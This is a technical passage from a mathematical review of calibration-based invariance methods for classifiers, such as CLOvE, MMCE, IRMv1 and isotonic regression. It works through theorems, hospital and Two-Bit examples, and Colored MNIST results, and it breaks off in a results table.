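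In Zheng's formula, the number of examples needed in each of $E$ environments is a constant divided by $E$, plus a fixed minimum. With the paper's illustrative constants and a target error of 0.1, this is $921/E+50$, or about 142 examples in each of ten environments.

The proof assumes that one classifier trained on the pooled data fits the training data at least as well as a separate best classifier for each environment. This is false whenever the environments conflict. For example, if a mark indicates illness at one hospital and health at another, no single rule based on the mark fits both, however many patients they supply. The formula is therefore reliable only if one classifier is best in every environment, which excludes the cases that calibration is meant to detect.

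Zheng's bound on the error in new environments also includes a term for how far those environments are from the training environments, and more data cannot reduce this term. A companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), studies regularized training with few examples, and its bound includes a similar term.

### Networks that memorize their training patients

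Large networks often interpolate, meaning they classify every training example correctly. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that interpolation can make invariance impossible to learn, even with a linear classifier and two environments that would otherwise be enough.

In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the $d$ features are Gaussian:

$$X\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}\bigl(y\mu_c+y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2I\bigr).$$

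The vector $\mu_c$ is the stable signal, and the perpendicular vector $\mu_s$ is the spurious one. Environments differ only in $\theta$, a number between −1 and 1 that sets the strength and direction of the spurious correlation. Training data come from two environments, with $N_1$ and $N_2$ examples, and $d$ is much larger than the total number of examples, $N$. A classifier's robust error is its error at the worst possible $\theta$.

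For a linear score $s=w^\top X$, the log-odds of the label are

$$\frac{2\,w^\top(\mu_c+\theta\mu_s)}{\sigma^2\|w\|^2}\,s.$$

Calibration in both environments requires these to be equal. Since the two values of $\theta$ differ, this means $w^\top\mu_s=0$. Requiring the two environments to have the same average score for a given label, or the same loss, gives the same equation. These definitions of invariance are therefore equivalent in this model, so a negative result about one applies to all. Calibration needs only two environments here because the variance is the same in every environment, unlike at North and South.

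The main theorem measures how clearly a classifier separates the training data by its normalized margin, the smallest value of $y\,w^\top x/(\|w\|\sigma\sqrt d)$ over the training examples. Under conditions on the sample sizes and on $\theta$, there are signal strengths, a dimension and a noise level for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

1. A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with a robust error below any chosen target.
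2. A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, separates the data with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
3. Any learned classifier that separates the data with at least a chosen margin, which can be arbitrarily small, has a robust error of at least 50%.

The third statement assumes that the directions of the two signals are random, so no algorithm can have them built in. A classifier that points exactly along $\mu_c$ would be invariant and could also separate the data, but no algorithm can distinguish it from the other separating classifiers using the data.

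The proof first shows that only the part of $w$ built from training examples matters, because in a high-dimensional space any other component is almost perpendicular to both signals. We can therefore write $w=\sum_i\beta_iy_ix_i$. The training examples are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so the classifier needs a sufficiently positive $\beta_i$ to classify example $i$ correctly with some margin.

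Suppose $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Each example from the first environment adds a little of $\mu_s$ to $w$. These contributions cancel only if the examples' weights sum to zero, but memorizing the examples requires every weight to be positive. If $\mu_s$ is sufficiently stronger than $\mu_c$, the classifier relies more on the spurious signal than on the stable one. Its error is then at least 50% in an environment where $\theta=-1$.

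The theorem covers only some pairs of environments. With 800 and 100 examples, it applies only when the second $\theta$ is above about −0.04, which excludes a second hospital where the spurious correlation is clearly reversed. Covering all values of $\theta$ would require a much greater imbalance between the two samples, or a larger margin than the theorem allows at these sizes.

Interpolation also weakens penalties computed on the training data. A network that classifies every training patient correctly can raise all its confidences toward 100%, which matches its accuracy at every training hospital. A calibration penalty such as CLOvE then approaches zero whatever features the network uses. Wald, Yona and colleagues prove a related result for IRMv1. When a linear classifier can separate the data and the penalty on the size of the weights approaches zero, IRMv1 favours the classifier with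 the largest margin, to which the negative result applies.

### A two-stage remedy

The algorithm in the first statement of the theorem imposes invariance on data that the classifier has not memorized:

1. Split the data from each environment in half. On the first half, compute a separate classifier for each environment, $w_1$ and $w_2$, by averaging the examples multiplied by their labels.
2. On the second half, choose two numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ and combine the classifiers into $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$. Maximize the average of label times score, subject to the condition that positive examples have the same average score in both environments.

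With unlimited data, the condition becomes $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2=0$. If $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, the solution is $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$. Subtracting half of the first classifier from the second cancels the spurious signal and leaves half of the stable one. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorize the data. Calibration would impose the same condition in this model, but Wald, Yona and colleagues analyse only the version based on average scores and do not test a calibration penalty.

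The simulations used 800 examples at $\theta=1$ and 100 at $\theta=0$, and were repeated with 15 random seeds. With few features, IRMv1 and four other methods for robust training had much better robust accuracy than ordinary training. Beyond roughly 100 features, the methods began to interpolate and their advantage faded, until IRMv1 was almost indistinguishable from ordinary training. The two-stage algorithm, which penalized differences in loss, did not interpolate and still learned robust classifiers as the number of features grew.

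A second experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 4,795 images, using between 50 and 2,500 random features derived from a pretrained network. They penalized differences between the two backgrounds in the share of waterbirds that the classifier missed.

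In ordinary one-stage training, the penalty reduced this difference on test images only until the classifier began to interpolate, at about 1,000 features. In the two-stage method, it reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. This is a modest gain, and the test images had the same kinds of background as the training images. The experiment therefore supports the claim that interpolation makes invariance penalties ineffective, but it does not show how well the two-stage method would work in a new environment.

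## Methods that reduce miscalibration in each environment

A calibration penalty detects little miscalibration when it is computed on patients the network has memorized, so calibrating across hospitals requires data held back from training. Wald and colleagues propose several ways to use such data. The simplest is to choose the best calibrated of several trained classifiers. Another is to remap the scores of a finished classifier, which requires only those scores and the diagnoses. The most involved is to retrain part of the network with a penalty on miscalibration at each hospital.

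### Isotonic regression on pooled data

Isotonic regression replaces each score with a new one and never reverses the order of two patients. If $f_i$ is the score of patient $i$, $y_i$ the diagnosis and $m$ the number of patients held back from all hospitals, the new scores come from the function $z$ that solves

$$\min_{z\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(z(f_i)-y_i\bigr)^2.$$

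Suppose five patients score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are ill. An unconstrained $z$ would map 0.4 to 1 and 0.6 to 0, reversing their order. Isotonic regression instead gives both patients the average of 1 and 0, so the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With thousands of patients, each new score is the illness rate among patients with neighbouring old scores.

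Wald and colleagues call this version "naive calibration" because it ignores which hospital each patient came from. It mainly reduces calibration error, and it reduces sharpness only where the regression merges scores that separated ill patients from healthy ones. The resulting model can still be miscalibrated at every hospital even if it is calibrated on the pooled data.

### The robust version

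Robust isotonic regression minimizes the squared error at the worst hospital instead of the pooled average:

$$\min_{z\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\ \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(z(f_{e,i})-y_{e,i}\bigr)^2,$$

where $N_e$ is the number of held-out patients from hospital $e$. An equivalent form is to minimize a number $t$ while requiring every hospital's squared error to be at most $t$. This is a convex problem, so standard solvers find the optimum.

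The earlier example of a score of 0.9, with illness rates of 85% at one hospital and 95% at another, shows how the two versions differ. Suppose every patient has this score. The naive version gives everyone the pooled illness rate, which is 0.90 if the hospitals are equally large and 0.86 if the first supplies 90% of the patients. The robust version ignores hospital size. For a new score $z$, the squared errors at the two hospitals are

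$$0.1275+(z-0.85)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.0475+(z-0.95)^2.$$

The constants are the uncertainty that remains even with the correct illness rate. The first hospital has the larger error for any $z$ near these rates, so the robust solution is $z=0.85$, which is right for the first hospital but ten points too low for the second. With equally large hospitals, the naive score of 0.90 would be only five points off at each.

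In this example, the robust version doubles the worst miscalibration, which Wald and colleagues intended it to limit. It actually limits the worst squared error, and a hospital whose patients are hard to diagnose can have the largest squared error even when its predictions are well calibrated. Subtracting each hospital's lowest achievable error before taking the maximum would fix this and, in the example, restore the score of 0.90.

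### What a monotone remapping can change

A binary classifier predicts illness when its score $f(X)$ exceeds one half. After isotonic regression, naive or robust, it predicts illness when the remapped score $z(f(X))$ exceeds one half. Since $z$ never decreases, this is the same as predicting illness when $f(X)$ exceeds some threshold. Isotonic regression therefore changes the classifier's accuracy only by moving its decision threshold.

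Moving a threshold can greatly change how many cases a classifier detects. The network of Chapagai and colleagues ranked Stanford patients well but detected only 0.8% of edema cases at the cutoff chosen on NIH data. But remapping a classifier's scores cannot make it rely less on a spurious feature. The rule based on the technician's mark alone has only two scores, so a new threshold can only make it follow the mark, call everyone ill or call everyone healthy. At hospital C, where the mark matches the diagnosis for 30% of patients, the best of these options is 50% accurate, while a classifier that uses the shadow would be 75% accurate.

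The argument fails with more than two classes, because remapping each class's scores separately can change which class has the highest score. Isotonic regression also works for numerical outcomes, where it fits a non-decreasing function of the prediction.

Temperature scaling is an even lighter method. It divides all log-odds by one positive number, so it does not change any of a binary classifier's decisions. *Robust Calibration with Multidomain Temperature Scaling* (2022) adapts it to several domains by requiring accurate calibration in every observed domain. The goal is to improve uncertainty estimates in new domains, which does not require the classifier's decisions to be correct.

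### Deriving MMCE

Miscalibration has to be part of the training loss to change which features a classifier uses. ECE is unsuitable as a loss term because it jumps whenever a prediction crosses from one bin to the next. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes a second problem, that ECE is highly sensitive to the choice of bins. *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain, 2018) proposed maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which needs no bins.

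Let $r$ be the classifier's confidence in the class it chooses, and let $c$ be 1 if that choice is correct and 0 otherwise. Confidence is calibrated if the residual $c-r$ averages zero at every level of $r$. In that case, for any function $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-r)\,h(r)]=0.$$

If confidence is not calibrated, accuracy lies above or below it throughout some interval. A function $h$ that peaks in this interval and is zero elsewhere gives a non-zero average. The largest average over all bounded continuous functions would therefore reveal any miscalibration, but nobody can search through all of them.

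Kumar and colleagues limit the search to functions built from a kernel $k(r,r')$, which measures how similar two confidences are. They also limit the size of these functions, as measured by a norm that comes with the kernel. The largest average then has a closed form, and its square on a sample of $m$ predictions is

$$\text{MMCE}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j).$$

Each pair of predictions contributes the product of its residuals, weighted more heavily when their confidences are close. Two overconfident mistakes at similar confidences raise the total, while a mistake paired with a correct prediction lowers it. The total is smooth in the confidences, so gradient descent can minimize it.

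Limiting the search loses nothing in principle if the kernel is "universal", meaning its functions can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with such a kernel and unlimited data, MMCE is zero if and only if confidence is calibrated. They also prove that MMCE never exceeds ECE for kernels with $k(r,r)=1$. An estimate of MMCE from $m$ predictions lies within $(4+\sqrt{-2\ln\delta})/\sqrt m$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% probability, this margin is 0.064 for 10,000 predictions and 0.64 for 100, so the bound is very loose for a single small batch.

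### CLOvE

Calibration loss over environments (CLOvE) is the sum of the squared MMCE of each training environment. Wald and colleagues add it to the ordinary loss with weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\ell^e(f_\theta)+\lambda\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\text{MMCE}_e^2(f_\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell^e$ for its loss at hospital $e$.

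For example, suppose a classifier makes ten predictions at confidence 0.9 at each of two hospitals. All ten are correct at the first hospital and eight at the second. Each correct prediction has a residual of 0.1 and each mistake one of −0.9. All confidences are equal, so $k=1$ for every pair, and the squared MMCE is simply the square of the average residual:

| Data | Correct | Sum of residuals | Average residual | Squared MMCE |
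|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Second hospital | 8 of 10 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pooled | 18 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CLOvE is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, although the pooled data show no miscalibration. The two differ because CLOvE leaves out pairs of patients at different hospitals. In the pooled sum, these pairs contribute −2, which cancels the +2 from pairs at the same hospital.

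No remapping can lower this penalty. If all twenty predictions move to a common confidence $r$, CLOvE becomes $(1-r)^2+(0.8-r)^2$, which is already at its minimum when $r=0.9$. To lower the penalty, the network has to give different scores to some patients who now share the same one. It can stop using the feature that means different things at the two hospitals, which is the purpose of the penalty, or it can learn to tell the hospitals apart.

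### Kernels, batches and the penalty weight

Kumar and colleagues use the Laplacian kernel $\exp(-|r-r'|/0.4)$, while Wald and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-2.5(r-r')^2)$. Both are universal, but they differ in how well they detect errors that cancel. Take ten predictions at confidence 0.7 and ten at 0.9, with eight correct in each group. The first group is underconfident by 0.1 and the second overconfident by 0.1:

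| Kernel | $k(0.7,\,0.9)$ | Squared MMCE, opposite errors | Squared MMCE if both groups were overconfident by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, width 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.0020 | 0.0080 |
| Gaussian, as in CLOvE | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 |

ECE is 0.1 in all four cases. Cancellation shrinks the penalty fourfold with the Laplacian kernel but twentyfold with the Gaussian, which treats confidences of 0.7 and 0.9 as nearly the same. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves a general version of this result. Its Laplace-kernel measure stays within polynomial bounds of the true distance from calibration, while a Gaussian-kernel measure can be exponentially small for a predictor that is clearly miscalibrated. Both measures reach zero only at perfect calibration, but training never reaches exactly zero, so the Laplacian kernel seems the better choice for CLOvE.

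Each batch needs enough patients from every hospital. A perfectly calibrated classifier with confidence 0.9 still has an average squared MMCE of $0.9\times0.1/m$ on a batch of $m$ predictions, because the share of correct predictions varies by chance. For $m=10$ this is 0.009, almost as large as each hospital's penalty in the example above. It falls to 0.0014 for 64 predictions and 0.0002 for 512.

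Wald and colleagues used batches of 512 images from each environment when they trained with CLOvE on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with colour as a spurious feature. Larger batches take much more computation because the number of pairs of examples grows with the square of the batch size. Wald and colleagues trained on the whole dataset at once for ordinary training and IRMv1, but judged this infeasible for CLOvE. Moderate batch sizes add little running time. Kumar and colleagues mostly used 128 examples and measured an increase of at most 10%.

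On real-world data, Wald and colleagues apply CLOvE as fine-tuning:

1. Train a network in the usual way, with ERM, IRM or another method.
2. Pass held-out data from several environments through it and record the values of its last hidden layer. For a language model, average a summary vector over the last four layers.
3. Train a new network with three hidden layers on these values, using the ordinary loss plus CLOvE, in batches of 64.

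Using held-out data preserves the mistakes that the penalty depends on. The two-stage remedy of Wald, Yona and colleagues splits the data for a similar reason, but its second stage fits only two numbers, whereas a network with three hidden layers could memorize the held-out patients too. Other invariance penalties carry a similar risk. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) reports that IRMv1 did worse on test data than methods whose training curves fell less sharply, and attributes this to overfitting the penalty.

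Kumar and colleagues also tried to address the shortage of mistakes by giving correct and incorrect predictions equal total weight. This improved their results but lost the guarantee. A classifier with confidence 0.9 that is correct 90% of the time has a weighted penalty of $(0.9-0.1)^2=0.64$ instead of zero. CLOvE uses the unweighted form.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy on the training hospitals one gives up for calibration. In the example of hospitals A and B, the rule based on the mark has a CLOvE of 0.02 and the one based on the shadow has a CLOvE of 0, but the shadow rule's loss is 0.124 higher, so its objective is lower only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 6.2. Kumar and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on data like the training data. This is risky for a new hospital, because ordinary validation accuracy favours the mark and hence a small $\lambda$.

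Wald and colleagues used a penalty weight of $\lambda=10^6$ to compare the training objectives of finished Colored MNIST models, which ranks the models almost entirely by the penalty. Such a large weight would be hard to use in training. On batches of 512, sampling noise would add about 370 to the objective for each environment even if the model were calibrated with a confidence of 0.75, while the ordinary loss is below 1. Kumar and colleagues avoid very large weights partly by penalizing MMCE itself rather than its square. Both are zero for the same classifiers, but the gradient of the square shrinks as calibration improves.

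### CLOvE and IRMv1 term by term

Like CLOvE, IRMv1 adds $\lambda$ times a sum of one penalty per environment to an ordinary loss. Each penalty is the squared derivative of the environment's loss with respect to a common factor that multiplies all log-odds. Researchers still use this form. For example, *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) applies it to directions that represent concepts inside language models.

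With cross-entropy loss and log-odds $s$, the derivative is the average of $(f(X)-Y)\,s$. If $s$ is positive, the classifier chooses "ill", and $Y-f(X)$ equals $c-r$. If $s$ is negative, both $Y-f(X)$ and $s$ have the opposite sign from $c-r$ and $|s|$, so their product is unchanged. The IRMv1 penalty at one hospital is therefore

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,|s_i|\,|s_j|,\qquad |s|=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

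This is the formula for squared MMCE with $|s_i||s_j|$ in place of the kernel. The two penalties differ only in how they weight pairs of residuals:

| | IRMv1 | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | $c-r$ | $c-r$ |
| Weight on a pair | $\lvert s_i\rvert\lvert s_j\rvert$ | $k(r_i,r_j)$ |
| Functions $h(r)$ tested | one, the log-odds | all that the kernel can build |
| Weight if both confidences are 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
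| Weight if both confidences are 0.99 | 21.1 | 1 |
| Cost for a batch of $m$ | proportional to $m$ | proportional to $m^2$ |

A classifier with zero CLOvE also has zero IRMv1 penalty, since calibration makes the average residual zero when weighted by any function of $r$, including the log-odds. But a classifier can have zero IRMv1 penalty and still have nonzero CLOvE. Suppose half the predictions at a hospital have confidence 0.7 and are correct 80% of the time, while the rest have confidence 0.9 and are correct 86.1% of the time. The residuals are 0.1 and −0.039. Weighted by log-odds of 0.85 and 2.20, they cancel, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero, while CLOvE's penalty is 0.0011.

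That number is small for the same reason as with the Gaussian kernel. CLOvE's advantage over IRMv1 is therefore clear in theory but could be hard to detect in noisy batches. CLOvE has no advantage when a classifier has only one level of confidence. For the rule based on the mark, IRMv1 gives 0.038 and CLOvE gives 0.02, and these values differ only by a factor of the squared log-odds.

### Confidence in the chosen class

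MMCE concerns the probability of the chosen class, whereas the definition of multi-domain calibration concerns the probability of illness itself. The difference can be serious. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals score 0.9 and the other half score 0.1:

| Hospital | Ill, among those who score 0.9 | Ill, among those who score 0.1 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 0% | 90% |
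| Second | 100% | 20% | 90% |

Every prediction has a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of predictions are correct at both hospitals, so CLOvE is zero. But a score of 0.9 corresponds to a risk of 80% at the first hospital and 100% at the second, so the classifier is neither calibrated nor invariant. Corollary 1 of Wald and colleagues states that CLOvE is zero if and only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated in every training environment. With MMCE as they define it, this holds for calibration of confidence but not of the probability in Lemma 1.

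The problem can be fixed by writing MMCE with the label $Y$ in place of $c$ and the probability $f(X)$ in place of $r$, as *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) does. With this change and the kernel of Wald and colleagues, the penalty in the example is 0.006 at each hospital. The change makes no difference when the problem is symmetric between the two classes, because any error at a score of 0.9 then has a mirror image at 0.1.

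Separately, their printed formula for correctness, combined with their definition of confidence, always gives $c=Y$, so a correct prediction that a patient is healthy counts as incorrect. They presumably meant to use Kumar and colleagues' definition of $c$.

The gap is wider with many classes. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that confidence calibration is hard to interpret because it averages over the predicted classes. They propose requiring calibration separately for each predicted class, which for a binary classifier amounts to calibrating the probability itself. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) treats MMCE as a special case of a kernel measure that covers the probabilities of all classes. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) doesn't recommend a way to fix miscalibration,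 but it makes the same distinction, applying MMCE to binary classifiers or the top class and the broader measure to all classes.

### Whether CLOvE is a proper scoring rule

Kumar and colleagues call MMCE a proper scoring rule, and Wald and colleagues call CLOvE one too. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Squared error and cross-entropy are strictly proper.

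MMCE is not strictly proper. The earlier constant classifier, which outputs 0.2 for everyone when 20% of patients are ill, has an MMCE of zero. Kumar and colleagues make the same observation about ECE, and Wald and colleagues acknowledge that the constant classifier is among the solutions of CLOvE in one of their constructed problems. MMCE also depends on pairs of predictions, so it is not an average of penalties for single forecasts. The theorem instead shows that MMCE is zero exactly when a classifier is calibrated, a property that *Calibrated Selective Classification* calls "faithfulness".

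CLOvE departs further from a proper scoring rule. At hospitals A and B, the mark rule outputs the true pooled illness rates of 80% and 20% and has a CLOvE of 0.02, while a constant output of 50% has a CLOvE of zero. CLOvE therefore ranks the constant above the true probabilities, which no proper scoring rule applied to the pooled data could do. This ranking is what makes CLOvE useful, since the pooled probabilities depend on the mark.

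The sharpness therefore has to come from the ordinary loss. Summed over A and B, the cross-entropy is 1.386 for the constant classifier and 1.125 for the shadow rule. Both have zero CLOvE penalty, so the shadow rule has the lower objective for every $\lambda$.

### Related penalties from 2025 and 2026

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) challenges the aim of calibrating each group to its own data. Kina and Petersen study X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many patients with this condition are treated with a chest drain, and networks learn to detect the drain. The paper treats patients with and without a drain as two groups. The condition is much more common among patients with a drain, so a classifier calibrated in both groups has to give them higher scores. In their view, calibrating by group causes networks to learn this shortcut.

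Their penalty instead compares average scores among patients with the same diagnosis:

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma_G\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid G,Y=1]\bigr)+\tfrac12\,\sigma_G\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid G,Y=0]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation across groups. This is close to the condition of Huh and Baidya, which also compares scores for a given label. Kina and Petersen describe the goal as calibration after adjusting every group to the same prevalence. With a common prevalence of 50%, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 in a group where 75% are ill and 0.96 in a group where 25% are ill.

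They also offer a version without retraining, which fits a separate remapping to each group and gives ill and healthy patients equal total weight. Unlike a single monotone function, separate remappings can change the order of patients from different groups. On images where the drain pointed to the wrong diagnosis, this raised the AUC of an ordinary network from 0.23 to 0.73. The method requires knowing each new patient's group. This is feasible when groups are defined by a chest drain, but when they are defined by hospital, there is no remapping for a hospital that supplied no training data.

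CLOvE's theory assumes that differences in prevalence come from recorded causes. Groups defined by a consequence of the diagnosis, such as a drain, violate this assumption, so the result does not refute CLOvE. It does show that the choice of environments matters, because a CLOvE penalty with these two groups as environments would push the network toward using the drain.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) compares the training data (the source) with unlabelled data from the new environment (the target). An extra output layer estimates $P(Y\mid X)$, and the penalty is the gap between the source and target averages of this estimate among cases with the same score. To make the penalty trainable, the method replaces hard bins with smooth ones and stores running estimates of each bin's average, so that small batches give unbiased gradients, unlike in CLOvE. But the method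 assumes covariate shift. For the mark rule, the extra layer would also estimate a risk of 80% for marked patients at hospital C, and the penalty would be zero even though their true risk is 30%.

Multicalibration is an alternative to a penalty. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for web-scale data that does not need users to specify the subgroups. This removes a practical obstacle, but it does not solve the earlier problem of inputs that reveal the hospital.

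CLOvE does not apply to numerical outcomes, since a numerical prediction is not simply correct or incorrect. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, penalize variation in the squared error along the range of predictions. For a predictor $g$ with squared error $R$ and average squared error $\bar\sigma^2$, the penalty is

$$\int\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[R\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le s\}\bigr]-\bar\sigma^2\,P(g(X)\le s)\Bigr)^2dP_g(s),$$

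where $P_g$ is the distribution of the predictions. The penalty is zero if the squared error is the same, on average, at every predicted value. This holds for the causal predictor when the noise in the outcome is independent of its predictions. When several environments are available, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty separately in each and add a second term that penalizes higher error in environments where someone has intervened.

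The penalty's structure resembles CLOvE, with cutoffs $s$ in place of the kernel, but its condition differs from calibration. Adding 5 to every output of the causal predictor would raise the squared error by 25 everywhere and leave the penalty at zero, so the ordinary loss has to correct such an offset. Conversely, a calibrated predictor fails the condition if outcomes are noisier for some predicted values than for others.

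## Experiments on constructed problems

In a constructed problem, the experimenter decides which feature is stable and which is spurious, and so knows the best invariant classifier in advance. When a method fails, we can tell whether its penalty favours the wrong classifier or training never finds the right one. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work in real hospitals, where a stable feature may not exist, the spurious one may not vary between training environments, and prevalence may not stay equal.

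### The Two-Bit problem

Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem to a label and two bits, each equal to 1 or −1. The label is equally likely to take either value. The stable bit $X_1$ differs from the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment. The colour bit $X_2$ differs from it with probability $\beta$, which varies between environments. Given the label, the two bits are independent.

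In the standard version, $\alpha=0.25$. The colour bit is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment. If both bits are positive, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y=1\mid X_1=X_2=1)=\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)+\alpha\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ this is 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.025) = 0.964. The table shows the probability of a positive label in each environment.

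| Bits observed | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.964 | 0.923 | 0.25 |
| Stable bit positive, colour bit negative | 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.964 |
| Stable bit positive, colour bit ignored | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ordinary training on the pooled data gives 0.944 for the first row and 0.346 for the second. This classifier follows the colour whenever the bits disagree, so its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% in the test environment. Its squared error in the test environment is 0.49, compared with 0.19 for a classifier that uses only the stable bit and 0.25 for one that always predicts 50%.

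### Why IRMv1 can keep the colour

The problem is symmetric, so we can consider only predictors whose output changes sign when both bits do. Outputs range from −1 to 1, and an output $f$ stands for the probability $(1+f)/2$. Two outputs determine such a predictor, one for when both bits are positive and one for when only the stable bit is positive, so we can plot each predictor as a point in a plane. Predictors that ignore the colour lie on the diagonal where the two outputs are equal.

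The IRMv1 penalty for one environment is zero whenever a single equation holds, and one equation in two unknowns describes a curve. Write the predictor as $f=w_1X_1+w_2X_2$, and let $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b=1-2\beta$. With squared loss, the curve is the ellipse

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab\,w_1w_2=a\,w_1+b\,w_2.$$

Two training environments give two ellipses, and the penalty vanishes in both environments wherever they cross. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2=w_2$. If $w_2=0$, then $w_1$ is 0 or $a$, which gives the constant predictor and the one based on the stable bit. Otherwise,

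$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These two extra solutions use the colour. They exist only if $a^2>1/2$, which means $\alpha<0.146$ when the stable bit is usually right. They do not depend on $\beta$, so adding training environments cannot remove them. With logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found similar solutions for $\alpha$ below 0.077. Neither range includes the standard version with $\alpha=0.25$, where IRMv1 can find the right answer.

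In their example of failure, $\alpha=0.1$ and the training values of $\beta$ are 0.2 and 0.25. The table compares the spurious solution's probabilities with the true ones.

| Bits observed | Output | True, $\beta=0.2$ | True, $\beta=0.25$ | True, $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.50 |
| Stable bit positive, colour bit negative | 0.647 | 0.692 | 0.75 | 0.988 |

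In both training environments, the output is slightly too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree. IRMv1 weights these errors by the size of the output, and the weighted errors cancel. The spurious solution also has a lower training loss than the stable bit alone, so strengthening the penalty leads IRMv1 to this solution and increases its reliance on colour. In the test environment, the solution's squared error is 0.19, compared with 0.14 for ordinary training and 0.09 for the stable bit.

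All three predictors nevertheless make the same decisions. Each follows the stable bit and is 90% accurate in every environment, so IRMv1's failure in this example affects the probabilities but not the accuracy.

### Why calibration rules it out

Calibration requires a separate equation for each score, so the calibrated predictors in one environment are isolated points instead of a curve. Among the symmetric predictors there are normally six:

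- the constant;
- the stable bit alone;
- the colour bit alone;
- both bits together, with the true probabilities;
- two hybrids that output 50% when the bits agree, or when they disagree, and the true probability otherwise.

The last four depend on $\beta$, so they change with the environment. Only the constant and the stable bit are calibrated in both training environments. CLOvE measures confidence in the chosen class, but this makes no difference for symmetric predictors, so its penalty is zero at the same two points. Wald and colleagues use this picture to argue that CLOvE succeeds where IRMv1 fails.

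The argument is about where the penalty is exactly zero, but in practice the penalty weight $\lambda$ also matters. The spurious solution in the table has a CLOvE penalty of only about 0.0007, so with squared error as the ordinary loss, the stable bit has a lower objective than this solution only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 31.

A very large $\lambda$ causes a different problem. Kamath and colleagues imitate sampling noise by setting the stable bit's error rate to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% in three environments instead of exactly 25%. Only the constant predictor then satisfies the strict form of IRMv1. CLOvE has the same weakness, since no single score for the stable bit is exactly right in all three environments. With cross-entropy as the ordinary loss, the constant predictor has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 7,700.

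### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues had posed the same problem with images. In their Colored MNIST dataset, the classifier must sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random and coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. As *Fishr* (2021) explains, a network that ignored the colour would ideally reach 75% accuracy. In practice, a network given only grey images reached 73.0%. Ordinary training with colour gave 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment.

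Wald and colleagues used this dataset to compare CLOvE with IRMv1 and ordinary training. In each setting where they compared test losses, they trained 100 networks per method with randomly drawn hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The table also includes a case where they found CLOvE's ideal solution hard to reach.

| Stable feature | Spurious feature, wrong in training | Wrong in test | Outcome |
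|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, wrong 5% of the time | Digit, 10% and 20% | 90% | Most CLOvE networks close to the best invariant classifier, IRMv1 networks scattered |
| Digit, wrong 25% of the time | Colour, 10% and 20% | 90% | Both methods find good networks, IRMv1 finds more |
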